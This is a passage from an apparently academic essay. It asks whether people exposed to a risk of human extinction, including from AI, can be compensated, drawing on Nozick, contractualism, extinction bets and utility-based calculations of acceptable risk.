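In these examples somebody is left to act, such as the undertaker, the publisher or Barbara. Extinction would leave nobody to act, and it would also remove the people most surviving preferences are about.

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) examines how much of what we value depends on later people. By "afterlife" he means only that other humans go on living after we die. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal span but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. He expects that most people would be horrified and that many of their projects would come to seem pointless. Some of that horror would be about loved ones dying, so he adds a second case from P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which no one has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early in this case, but Scheffler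 still expects apathy and despair. He infers that, in some respects, the arrival of people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival.

Scheffler calls his view a conjecture and relies partly on a novelist's imagination. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning could survive the knowledge that humanity will end. This dispute is about how people would feel if they knew extinction was coming. Compensation raises the narrower question of which wishes could come true once everyone is dead, and on that question Scheffler's examples are hard to dispute.

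Many wishes can be fulfilled after a person's death only if other people survive. A researcher looking for a cure for cancer wants patients to recover, a novelist usually wants readers, and the members of a church or a nation want it to continue. Parents want their children to do well, and extinction kills the children. The wish in Stemplowska's example of Carlyle's manuscript can be fulfilled only if someone finds out the truth. Scheffler adds that many people want to be remembered, and that some feel the forgotten are more thoroughly gone. This wish is especially important for compensation because Stemplowska suggests remembering victims of injustice when we know almost nothing about them, conjecturing that most people in many cultures would want it. Extinction leaves no one to remember the victims, so it rules out the form of repair that is available for almost any other victim.

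Fewer wishes can be fulfilled with no people left. Someone may want an archive to stay intact or a forest to keep growing. A conservationist may want wolves to return to a valley, and human extinction might cause this by removing the farmers. On a desire theory, the wolves' return would slightly reduce her loss, though the person responsible for the extinction could hardly take credit for that reduction.

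Even these wishes often involve people. Most archivists preserve documents for someone to read, so a vault that no one will ever open gives them little of what they wanted. Many conservationists want their grandchildren to see the wolves. The wishes that can still be fulfilled after human extinction are those of people who value the forest or the wolves for their own sake and would be content if no human ever saw them again.

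Scarre briefly discusses the dodo, the last of which were eaten by sailors on Mauritius about three centuries ago. He thinks it far-fetched to say that dodos are suffering a misfortune now. He suggests that the victims were the dodos that were once alive, perhaps especially the last few generations, whose interest in passing on their genes would go unfulfilled. Dodos probably had no such interest beyond wanting to mate and look after their chicks. Humans do care whether their kind continues, so the same reasoning applies to them with more force. It shows how extinction could harm people who are already dead, but not what could be given to them as compensation.

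### Machines as executors

Machines might carry out some human wishes after everyone had died. *Children of Men* and the asteroid scenario rule this out, but people are already designing software to act for the dead. In *Generative Ghosts*, Morris (2024) expects that within our lifetimes people may commonly create AI agents to interact with their relatives or the wider world after they die. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, a person signs an "agentic will", and once others have verified the death, an autonomous AI agent acts for that person indefinitely.

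Both proposals assume that the agent has living people to deal with. But suppose the shopkeeper who wanted gorillas to have her money leaves behind machines that grow fruit and deliver it to a reserve. If the machines could power and repair themselves, they could keep doing this without people. If an AI system had caused the extinction, the machines would also have to survive alongside it.

But nobody could correct them. In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Crawford (2026) explains that the classical rule requires every trust to have an identifiable beneficiary who can enforce it. She argues that the rule was meant to ensure that someone could monitor the trustee. The law already allows trusts for animals, but a gorilla can't complain to a court, and after extinction there would be no court.

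Lam (2019) raises a related worry in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*. He imagines a country where people can write a vote into their wills that counts in every election forever. He thinks we should reject this because the dead no longer gain or lose from political institutions and can't learn new facts. After extinction, there would be no living voters for the machines to impose on, but the shopkeeper still wouldn't know what had happened since her death. If the gorillas gathered at the feeding station and spread a disease there, the machines would have to guess whether she would want them to stop feeding them. Stemplowska accepts that we become less able to say what a dead person would want as circumstances change, and human extinction would be a very large change.

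Machines would be worse at fulfilling wishes that involve people. A program could open the file of a forgotten novel every morning, or read out the names on a war memorial, but this would imitate the act without achieving its purpose. The novelist, for example, wanted someone to enjoy the book.

More advanced machines might enjoy it. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that human-like machines could give us the kind of afterlife Scheffler describes. They would need to see the world roughly as we do and share enough of our values to continue our science, art and traditions. Danaher answers the objection that such machines might feel nothing by arguing that we can only infer other people's feelings from their behaviour, and should judge machines the same way.

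If he is right, these machines could be readers and remember us. But they would then be successors, so a world containing them would not count as extinction in the sense used here. They might also take over collective projects. Masny examines Knutzen's proposal that unfinished projects such as science give us a reason to prevent extinction, and perhaps these machines could finish the science. Simpler machines could store the results, but nobody would understand those results.

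Carrying out a wish is also different from compensating someone. If the shopkeeper pays for the fruit machines out of her savings, they carry out her will, as a solicitor would after an ordinary death. The machines would count as compensation only if the company that caused the catastrophe provided them because of the harm, which it could do only in advance. On a desire theory, the shopkeeper would then gain something from the company, unless the gorillas would have had the fruit anyway.

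Meyer's symbolic compensation is even harder to automate. A company could record an apology to play after everyone has died. But symbolic compensation is supposed to express that the wrongdoer would really compensate the victims if that were possible. A company that records its apology before taking the risk could still choose not to take it, so the apology would not be very convincing. Meyer also says that we can express our recognition of dead victims only to living people, and after extinction there would be none.

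### How much remains after extinction

If hedonism is true, no one can compensate the dead after extinction or after any other killing. On a desire theory, some compensation is possible, but the shopkeeper's case suggests that it would be small. Suppose she wanted her daughter to take over the shop, her customers to remember her, and the gorillas to have fruit. Extinction defeats the first two wishes, and the machines can fulfil the third. Even if she was very fond of gorillas, feeding them would not come close to making up for her own lost years, and on this theory her daughter's death is a further harm to her.

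On the objective-list theory, which goods the dead could still receive after extinction depends on the list. Honour after death needs people to give it, and a parent can't gain from the success of children who have died. True beliefs might be easier to supply, but extinction would mostly make the beliefs of the dead false. Everyone who had died expecting humanity to last for thousands of years would have been wrong, and would be worse off for the same reason as Walken.

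The dispute about the missing subject makes little difference to these amounts. It is about whether the shopkeeper benefits before death, after death or never, and the gorillas eat the same quantity of fruit in each case.

Stemplowska's argument might allow the machines to mitigate a little of the injustice even if the shopkeeper gains no well-being from them. But the duties she argues for fall on the living, and extinction would leave nobody to have them. Meyer's view applies even less well, because Barbara's promise can survive Nobel's death but not her own, and the trust it protects is trust among living people.

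A company that wanted to leave the shopkeeper fruit machines would therefore have to arrange this while she was alive, when it could ask her whether she would rather have the money.

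## Does payment before a catastrophe count as compensation for it?

If the shopkeeper takes the money, it is ex ante compensation, because she has it before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will happen. The missing-recipient argument assumes ex post compensation, which comes after the harm, but Nozick's definition doesn't require compensation to come afterward. If Olsson pushes $420 through Anderson's letterbox on Monday and takes the bicycle on Tuesday, Anderson ends up no worse off than if Olsson had left him alone, though he may still be angry that nobody asked him.

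So paying before the harm does not by itself stop a payment from counting as compensation. A payment for a risk of extinction is harder to assess than Olsson's $420, because Olsson knows he will take the bicycle, while an AI company would be paying for something that may never happen.

### Three ways to treat a risky act

Risk troubled Nozick because he believed in natural rights. People who believe in such rights usually hold that stealing even a penny violates them, so they can't say that a harm is too small to count. They then have difficulty saying on principle which probabilities of harm are too small to count. Nozick saw three ways to treat an act that might injure other people. We can prohibit it and punish it even if nobody gets hurt, permit it if the agent compensates the people it actually hurts, or permit it if the agent compensates everyone it puts at risk, whether or not they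 are hurt.

Suppose a factory exposes each of its 10,000 neighbours to an independent 1% chance of an injury that $1 million would compensate for. The owner could pay $1 million to each of the hundred or so people who are injured, or pay all 10,000 neighbours $10,000 each for the risk. Either would cost about $100 million. If everyone is paid, the neighbours can still choose to pool the money and give $1 million to each person who gets hurt. Nozick thought that paying everyone was fairer but enormously cumbersome, since someone would have to work out who had exposed whom to how much risk.

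Nozick wrote, "Risks of death present the hardest issues". A dead person can't receive payment, and he saw obvious flaws, from that person's point of view, in paying relatives, favourite charities or the keepers of an elaborate grave instead. He suggested that if no one can compensate a death, the next best thing might be to compensate everyone who faces the risk of it.

### Selling a claim to payment after death

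Nozick also found a way for people to benefit during their lives from money that falls due when they die. Suppose the factory's process kills instead of injuring, the law awards $1 million to the estate of each victim, and the shopkeeper lives next door. She will never see the $1 million, but she can sell the right to it to a company that buys many such rights. The claim has an expected value of

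0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000,

so no sensible buyer will pay more than that. The actual price will be somewhat lower, depending on interest rates and on how many buyers are competing. A company that bought claims from all 10,000 neighbours would spend up to $100 million and collect about the same amount from the hundred or so deaths.

Nozick admitted that this does not fully compensate anyone who dies. A neighbour killed by the process received $10,000 for a loss legally valued at $1 million, while some 9,900 others received the same amount though they suffered no such loss. He claimed only that each neighbour might find the arrangement reasonably satisfactory beforehand.

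The arrangement fails for extinction. There is a 99% chance that nobody dies and the claim pays nothing. In the other 1% of cases, the buyer is dead, and so is everyone at the company that owed the money. Since the claim never pays, its price is zero. If the shopkeeper had a 0.6% chance of dying in a local accident and a 0.4% chance of dying in an extinction, a buyer would offer at most $6,000, because the claim could pay out only after a local accident. A buyer in New Zealand might pay something for claims on a catastrophe likely to spare New Zealand, but the company responsible would also have to survive with enough money to pay for several billion deaths.

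Any money the shopkeeper gets for this risk must therefore come from whoever creates it, not from a trader who hopes to collect later.

### Bets on the end of the world

Two people who disagree about whether extinction is near can still trade on it if the one who fears it is paid beforehand. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks it fanciful to worry that AI will soon end the world, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, fears that it will. In an ordinary bet, Yudkowsky could never collect his winnings. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes their solution. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the earth. If Yudkowsky dies an ordinary death,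 the debt passes to his main heir, provided that person inherits more than $200 from him.

Let *p* be the probability that Yudkowsky gives to the end of the world. If he values a dollar in 2017 as much as a dollar in 2030, he gains on average when

$100 > (1 − *p*) × $200,

which means when *p* is more than one half. Caplan regards the deal mainly as a bet on interest rates, because money doubles between 2017 and 2030 at about 5.5% a year. He has since found a second pessimist willing to take $250 and repay $500 by the same date, as Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, so this time he expects to double his money in less than four years.

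These payments are not compensation, because Caplan isn't building AI and the pessimist must repay him double if everyone survives. The bet is a loan that only extinction would cancel. But it shows that money can be worth having to someone who expects to die with everyone else. Caplan describes the money as extra spending money for the last days. If the shopkeeper spent $10,000 on a trip to see wild gorillas, she would still have had the trip, whatever happened afterwards. If she put the money in a pension, she would probably get nothing from it unless humanity survived.

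Money paid before a catastrophe, unlike money paid after it, can also help prevent it. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, describes sending €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. In return, Colbourn promised to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. Commenters objected that a pessimist gains nothing from such a bet if he has to set aside enough money to repay it. Colbourn answered that his main aim was to make extinction less likely, and that a donation to PauseAI now was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028. If an AI company paid everyone for bearing the risk, some of them would probably spend the money on trying to stop the company.

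Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and he thinks people who took the view seriously would. But few pessimists are certain. Colbourn put the chance of doom at perhaps 60%, and someone who spends everything on that basis has a 40% chance of being alive and ruined. An outright payment avoids this problem because the recipient doesn't have to give it back.

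### Insurance that pays first

Nate Soares, who wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, thinks that in a saner world AI developers would have to buy "apocalypse insurance". He begins with ordinary liability insurance. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing ten times as much damage as they can pay for. If each of them puts a tenth of their money into a fund, it will cover the one accident they should expect. Without the fund, whoever causes the accident goes bankrupt and the victims bear most of the loss.

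An ordinary insurance policy against causing extinction would be almost free. An insurer needs to charge about $10 million to cover a 1% chance of a $1 billion oil spill. It could cover $1 billion of liability for human extinction for the cost of the paperwork, because it would never have to pay a claim. The developer would have a valid certificate, but nobody would be safer or richer. The premium also wouldn't rise if the developer became more reckless, whereas a shipping company with bad captains soon has to pay higher premiums.

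Soares therefore wants the developer to immediately pay each person it puts at risk, in exchange for being allowed to take the risk. He compares this to air travel. A plane flying over a house has a tiny chance of crashing into it, so the airline might in principle owe the residents a tiny sum. If the risk is small and the flight is profitable, the airline can pay the residents enough that they prefer the deal, and still make a profit.

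Apocalypse insurance is an odd name for this, since the developer pays strangers instead of an insurer and nobody can claim anything after a loss. Like good insurance, it costs more when the danger is greater, so a developer could save money by being more careful. Soares doubts that the world has institutions that could run such a scheme. He describes it mainly to argue that developers are taking something valuable from everyone else without paying for it, and that even people who dislike regulation should object.

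### Is exposure to risk a harm?

The shopkeeper might reasonably ask what her cheque is for. If it is for her death, it is far too small, and she may not die. If it is for the risk, the company has to explain what she has lost by being exposed to it. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on his sleeping housemate. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. He has certainly wronged her, but she slept just as well as she would have otherwise, and it isn't clear that she has lost anything he could compensate her for.

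Under the law of negligence, a person can't sue merely for being exposed to a risk, however foreseeable and unreasonable the risk was. Adar and Perry (2023) explain this rule and argue against it in *Negligence Without Harm*. Applied to extinction, the rule means that nobody can ever sue, because nobody has suffered any damage before the catastrophe and nobody is left to bring a claim after it.

Most philosophers who have written about this agree with the law that risk is not a harm. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, argues that risk is harmful in a small range of cases at most, so its moral importance must come from something else. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* rejects three recent attempts to prove that risk is a harm, whether we understand risk as a matter of what people know or as a fact about the world. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry also argues against the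 idea, in an argument summarised by the student law journal *LEX LOCI 2013*. If the laws of nature already settle what will happen, a person with complete information would see no risks, only some people who were going to get hurt and others who were not. That person would know either that the shopkeeper was safe and her $10,000 was a windfall, or that she was about to die and had received a trivial sum for it.

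A minority disagrees. Placani argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that someone who intentionally imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it can both wrong and harm them. Zhou argues in *Undesirably risky affairs* that a risk can harm people who don't want to run it. Zhou's view resembles the desire theory of well-being. If the housemate wanted nobody to point a gun at her, the man frustrated that desire even though she slept through it. If a risk can itself be a harm, the shopkeeper has already lost something by the time her cheque arrives, though much less than her life.

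Fear is easier to count as a harm, because people feel it. If the shopkeeper lies awake worrying about extinction, or decides not to have another child because of it, she suffers a loss while she is still alive to be compensated. Nozick wondered in a footnote whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquillisers instead of money. But a scheme that paid only for fear would give nothing to people who had never heard of the danger, and sending them money with an explanation would frighten many of them.

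People may be owed payment for a risk even if it never causes harm. Ferretti, in *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation*, accepts that a risk may leave people's welfare unchanged but thinks it worsens their prospects. She proposes that polluters improve those prospects by paying a levy in advance to people whose health they endanger. The philosopher David McCarthy goes further, holding that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. On his theory, which Handfield and Pisciotta defend in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, someone who imposes a risk owes compensation for it. A person who gives you a one in ten chance of losing $100 can compensate you by paying you $10 now or by guaranteeing to pay you the $100 if you lose it. The guarantee benefits you even if you never need to use it.

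Handfield and Pisciotta use one of McCarthy's examples to explain why it matters whether compensation is for the risk or for the harm. Scientists accidentally expose Jones, a hospital visitor, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of a fatal cancer. If a court waits to see whether she falls ill, probably no sum will make up for her death. But before the accident she might have accepted so small a risk for a reasonable fee, which the scientists can pay her now. Compensating her for the risk is therefore easier than compensating her for the cancer. With extinction, nobody could honour a guarantee to compensate people afterwards, so immediate payment is the only method left.

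Even so, the payment doesn't pass Nozick's test as the $420 for the bicycle did. If Jones stays healthy, she is better off than if the accident had never happened, and if she gets cancer, she is much worse off. She is "no worse off" only in the sense that her prospects, with the money, were as good as before. Likewise, the shopkeeper's payment can compensate her for living under the risk, but if the catastrophe comes, it leaves nearly all the loss of her life uncompensated.

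### What the unlucky can still ask for

Contractualists who follow Scanlon disagree about whether compensation in advance is enough. They hold that we should act only on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and they compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. On their view, it is therefore wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort. When an act is risky, ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects beforehand, while ex post contractualists consider the position of whoever will end up hurt, even if nobody can yet tell who that will be.

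Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, tests both views on Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a one in a million chance over a lifetime of being injured by debris from a plane, so about ten injuries are expected. One scheme pays each victim $500,000 after the injury, which Endörfer supposes is full compensation. The other pays all ten million people 50 cents each in advance and gives the injured nothing more. Both schemes cost about $5 million and have an expected value of 50 cents per person. If the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar, anyone who went by expected value would prefer it. Jeb takes the dollar, and falling debris later severs his left arm. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that the dollar was his compensation, and that ex ante contractualists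 cannot avoid saying this.

Ex ante contractualists might reply that other people still have a duty to help Jeb. Endörfer answers that if this duty is generous enough to replace the $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main attraction, which is that it prohibits less. If the duty covers only a trip to hospital, Jeb is still far worse off than he needed to be. Ex ante contractualists might also say that cautious people would rather have cover for a serious injury than a little cash, but most would take the cash if there were enough of it. If everyone took a guaranteed $10,000, Jeb would still be $490,000 short.

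This objection is strong against paying everyone in advance for the risk of losing an arm, but much weaker when the risk is extinction. Telling Jeb that he already got his dollar is callous because other people could easily give him half a million more. After extinction, nobody could give the shopkeeper anything, so nobody would be refusing her. She would still have received too little, but no other scheme would have given her more after the event.

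Endörfer regards death as a harm that no payment can compensate. His version of ex post contractualism generally prohibits any practice that is almost certain to kill someone, unless it prevents more deaths than it causes, as letting ambulances break traffic rules does. He accepts that planes might therefore have to stop flying over houses. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. On that view, a payment in advance could answer the shopkeeper's objection to living under the risk, but not her objection to dying.

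### When everyone lives or dies together

Jeb's neighbours, who were lucky that the debris missed them, can compensate him for his arm, but extinction leaves no one who was spared and could pay. We can see what difference this makes by keeping each person's risk the same and changing only how the deaths are connected.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) discusses cases by the philosopher Michael Otsuka in which each of forty million Californians has a one in forty million chance of dying. In one case, a giant roulette wheel in the sky drops a ball that kills exactly one of them. In another, each Californian has a separate gun overhead, and each gun fires independently of the others. We can add a third case, in which a single bomb has a one in forty million chance of going off and would kill everyone if it did.

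| Case | Each person's risk | Chance that anyone dies | Average number of deaths | Californians who could pay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 100% | 1 | All but one |
| Separate guns | 1 in 40 million | 63% | 1 | Almost certainly nearly all |
| Single bomb | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 | None, if it goes off |

Paying people in proportion to their own risk would give each Californian the same sum in all three cases, but the money is less useful against the bomb. A mother threatened by one of the separate guns can spend her payment on life insurance, and if her gun fires, the insurer will use other people's premiums to support her children. Insurance wouldn't help her family against the bomb, which would also kill her children and the insurer's other customers.

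Dying with everyone else may also be worse for her than dying alone, because many of her wishes can be fulfilled only if other people survive. If so, she would need more money to accept the bomb than the gun, even though her chance of dying is the same. The shopkeeper is in the same position. A buyer would pay nothing for her claim to compensation after death in the case where she could lose the most.

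Ex ante contractualists see no difference between the three cases, because each Californian's chance of death is the same. Ex post contractualists do distinguish them, but in a strange way. Steuwer suggests they consider the objection of "the worst-off Californian", whoever that turns out to be, and discount it by the chance that this person escapes harm. Under the wheel, the worst-off Californian is certain to die, so the objection has its full strength. Under the guns it has 63% of that strength, and under the bomb only one forty-millionth. Since contractualists don't add up objections, the bomb is by far the least objectionable of the three. The result would be the same if the bomb threatened eight billion people instead of forty million.

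Endörfer's view has a similar consequence, because he lets ex post contractualists discount a harm when it is far from certain that anyone will suffer it. They would ground the airliners, which are almost certain to kill a farmer eventually, but might permit a small chance of killing everyone. This is hard to accept. Anyone who thinks the bomb is worse than the wheel has to appeal to something other than the strongest individual objection, such as the total number of deaths or the final value that Frick sees in humanity. Paying each person for their own risk does not compensate for that extra badness.

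### A price for permission

Perhaps the company is buying the shopkeeper's permission rather than compensating her. Besides full compensation, Nozick describes market compensation, which is what the person would have obtained by negotiating first. The shopkeeper might be barely content with $10,000, but she could have held out for $50,000 if the company stood to make a fortune from her agreement. Nobody can know the market figure without bargaining with her.

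If she bargains and agrees, her money is like the extra wages of a miner who takes a dangerous job. Her agreement, more than the money, answers the complaint that the company is risking her life. If the company sends her a cheque without asking, the nearest comparison is compulsory purchase, in which a government takes someone's land and pays for it whether or not the owner wants to sell. *Theories of compensation* (2009) places this "just compensation" beside the damages that courts award for wrongful injuries. But governments have the power of compulsory purchase only over property, and a private company has no such power over people's lives.

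Payment that covers the whole loss doesn't always make an act permissible. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people load five of a gun's six chambers, aim at a stranger's legs, pull the trigger once and compensate the victim in full. The rule is clearly unacceptable, not only because of how severe the injury could be but also because it would let anyone with enough money treat other people's bodies as available for use.

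Permission is especially difficult to obtain when a risk is shared. One miner can refuse a dangerous job while another accepts it, because the mine endangers only those who go down it. Extinction would also kill the people who turned down an AI company's offer. If a single person refuses, the company must either give up the project, which denies everyone else the deal they wanted, or go ahead without that person's permission. Nozick was willing to consider allowing risky acts without prior consent when consent was impossible or extremely expensive to get, for instance because the person had taken a six-month vow of silence in a monastery. He expressly excluded cases where consent is hard to get because the person refuses.

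The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested a way to do without individual payments. He thought people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, since each gains the freedom to impose the same risks in return. This would explain why drivers don't pay every pedestrian they pass. But the shopkeeper has no project that might kill everyone at the AI company, so she gains nothing from a mutual agreement to allow such risks.

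Nozick noticed that Fried's arrangement is also unfair to children. A child killed by a car has never driven one, and the fact that the driver faced the same danger as a child does little to make up for that. Payment in advance has a similar defect, because a baby can neither agree to a risk of extinction nor spend the money she gets for it. If her parents put the money in a trust until she is eighteen, it becomes a success-dependent benefit, meaning one that people get only if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

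Her parents could instead spend the money at once, on a warmer house or more time at home with her. She would benefit before she died, but her parents would have chosen the benefits and decided for her whether to accept the offer. Other people have similar problems. A man with advanced dementia may not understand the offer, a prisoner may have little to buy, and a member of an isolated tribe may have no use for money. A company could give them food, medicine or companionship instead, and some of them would be better off, but it would still not have their permission.

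## Could any sum be large enough, and could AI's own gains supply it?

Suppose the AI company could ask everyone on earth for permission, and would give up its project if anyone refused. It would have to offer the shopkeeper enough that she would rather have the money and the risk than neither. Whether any sum is large enough depends on the size of the risk and the point at which extra money stops improving her life.

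### The acceptance condition

Economists use a utility function, *u*(*x*), to describe how good a person's life is at each level of consumption. Here *x* is the shopkeeper's yearly spending as a multiple of what she spends now, so *x* = 2 means she spends twice as much. Setting the utility of death at 0 is a choice of scale, like setting 0°C at the freezing point of water. Any life she prefers to death then has a utility above 0.

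If she refuses the offer, she gets *u*(1). If she accepts, she has a probability *p* of dying, which gives her 0, and a probability 1 − *p* of living with utility *u*(*x*). She therefore accepts only if

(1 − *p*) × *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(1).

To put numbers into this condition, we need to know how much she values being alive compared with having more to spend. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from the values that American policymakers put on safety, which imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. The average American in his calculation consumes $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. He combines this with a number for how quickly utility flattens as people get richer, which economists call relative risk aversion. If that number is 2, the utility function is

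*u*(*x*) = 7 − 1/*x*.

The shopkeeper's present life then has a utility of 6. Doubling her consumption raises it to 6.5, and multiplying her consumption by ten raises it to 6.9, but no fortune would get it to 7. Putting this function into the acceptance condition and solving for *x* gives

*x* ≥ (1 − *p*) / (1 − 7*p*).

For a 1% risk, she needs about 1.06 times her present consumption. If she spends $40,000 a year, that is roughly another $2,600 a year for the rest of her life. For a 10% risk she needs three times her consumption, and for a 14% risk she needs 43 times, or about $1.7 million a year. Her risk ceiling is one in seven, or about 14.3%, where the bottom of the fraction is zero and no payment is enough. Even unlimited wealth would give her a life worth no more than 7, and a six in seven chance of such a life is worth no more than the 6 she already has.

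Utility might flatten more slowly than this. If relative risk aversion is 1, the function is *u*(*x*) = 6 + ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of consumption then adds about 0.69 to her utility, however rich she already is. Since her utility has no upper limit, a large enough payment can make up for any risk short of certain death.

| Risk of death | Multiple needed if *u*(*x*) = 7 − 1/*x* | Multiple needed if *u*(*x*) = 6 + ln *x* |
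|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 1.46 | 1.37 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.95 |
| 14% | 43 | 2.66 |
| 1 in 7 | No multiple is enough | 2.72 |
| 50% | No multiple is enough | 403 |

The two functions give almost the same answer for a 1% risk but completely different answers for a 50% risk. It is therefore hard to tell from people's behavior which is right, because the risks miners and drivers accept for money or convenience are usually much smaller than 1%.

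There are still reasons to prefer the function with a ceiling. Economists mostly assume that relative risk aversion is above 1, and Jones finds the consequences of the logarithm unappealing. If AI could deliver unlimited consumption, a society with logarithmic utility should accept any risk short of certain annihilation. The logarithm also has a ceiling in practice, because the shopkeeper would accept a 90% risk only if her consumption were multiplied by a 24-digit number, which is more than any economy could produce.

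The ceiling's exact level is much less certain than its existence. If relative risk aversion is 3 instead of 2, the ceiling falls from one in seven to one in thirteen.

### Heirs, wealth and people who refuse any price

The acceptance condition gives no weight to money the shopkeeper leaves behind. For an ordinary risk this would be a mistake, because a miner may take a dangerous job partly to provide for his children if he dies. Suppose leaving her children rich is worth up to 1 unit of utility to the shopkeeper if she alone dies. Her ceiling then rises from one in seven to at most one in six. Extinction removes this benefit because it also kills the children. She may well think dying together with everyone she loves is worse than dying alone, and if she gives it a utility of −1, her ceiling falls to one in eight.

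Her ceiling also depends on how much she already has. With the first function, a person who consumes *c* times the American average has a risk ceiling of 1/(7*c*). Someone who consumes half the average would accept a risk of up to about 29% for a large enough payment. Someone who consumes ten times the average would refuse anything above about 1.4%, because money can do little more for her. If the company needs everyone's permission, the risk of its project can't exceed what the richest people will accept.

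The same formula gives absurd results for the poor. At a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, 7 − 1/*x* equals zero, which would make life no better than death. Hundreds of millions of people live on less than that and still think life is better than death. Jones chose his numbers to fit Americans, so they don't show what a farmer in a poor country would accept. His broader point, that poorer people have more to gain from a gamble on higher living standards, is more plausible, and it also means that a company could buy their permission cheaply.

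Some people would say that no amount of money could make up for any risk to their lives. The legal scholar Robert Cooter proposed that the law should put a price on the risk of an irreparable harm, since it can't put one on the harm itself. Ayal, in *Can We Compensate for Incompensable Harms?*, doubts that this solves the problem. Most parents would be offended if asked how much money they would take for their child's life, and he asks whether they would be comfortable naming a price for risking that life.

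Ayal separates two reasons why a person might have no price for her life. She may be unable to compare her life with money, or she may compare them and rank her life above any sum. He thinks the second describes most people's attitude to the death of a child. Someone who applied it strictly to her own life would have a risk ceiling of zero, so she would never cross a road to collect a parcel. People do cross roads, so most of them must accept some risks for fairly small benefits. The acceptance condition doesn't require them to have a price for certain death, and with the first utility function they have none.

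### Paying everyone at once

The company could triple one shopkeeper's consumption by taking the money from its shareholders. It couldn't do this for eight billion people, because the shareholders are among those at risk and would want compensation too. If everyone needs three times as much as now to accept a 10% risk, average consumption has to triple. Taxes and gifts can't raise the average, because they only move consumption from one person to another.

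A thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so many poor people might accept the risk of extinction in return for rich people's money. But the rich would refuse, because they would then be poorer and in just as much danger.

Borrowing doesn't remove this limit either. A company can borrow against its future profits, but humanity as a whole has nobody to borrow from. People can't enjoy more food and better houses before the risk unless someone produces them by then. They could consume more by investing less, but the survivors would then have fewer factories and homes.

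A rough calculation gives the scale. Governments compare safety measures using the value of a statistical life. As Andrew Leigh explains in his Australian Treasury lecture, economists derive it from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If people will each pay $2,700 to avoid a one in a thousand chance of death, the value is $2.7 million. That is also the worldwide figure in the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, in 2022 dollars. At this rate, a 1% risk is worth $27,000 to the average person, and paying eight billion people would cost

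8 billion × $27,000 = $216 trillion.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts world output of about $126 trillion for 2026. The payment would therefore equal about 1.7 years of world output, on top of what people already consume. Spread over forty years, it would be only about 4% of current output each year, but most instalments would arrive after the risk.

The $2.7 million is an average over countries with very different incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for the United States. The OECD generally recommends different values for different countries, because richer people will pay more for safety. Under that approach, the company would pay a shopkeeper in Chicago far more than one in Dhaka for the same risk of death. Paying everyone at the American rate would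 avoid this but would cost about $1,136 trillion, or nine years of world output.

These values also come from choices that people may make badly. Ayal points out that a 1% risk of losing $100,000 and a 50% risk of losing $2,000 have the same average loss, yet people take the more likely loss more seriously. They also buy more earthquake insurance after an earthquake is in the news, although their houses are in no more danger than before. Since most people make the same mistakes, averaging over many people doesn't remove the error.

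The value of a statistical life mostly reflects what people will pay to avoid a risk, while compensation depends on what they would want in return for accepting it, and the gap between the two grows with the risk. With the first utility function, the shopkeeper would give up 5.7% of her consumption to avoid a 1% risk and would want 6.5% more to accept it. For a 10% risk, she would give up at most 37.5%, because she needs the rest to live on, but she would want 200% more to accept it. Multiplying the $216 trillion by ten would therefore greatly underestimate the cost of compensating people for a 10% risk.

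Risks of this size are plausible. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI alone was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

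*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), where the survey appears, asks how much it would be worth paying to prevent the catastrophe. If an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the $85,000 the United States produces per person each year. Jones then allows that spending may not work very well. In his central case, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output on prevention each year for a decade. In some other cases, where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it, the best policy is to spend nothing.

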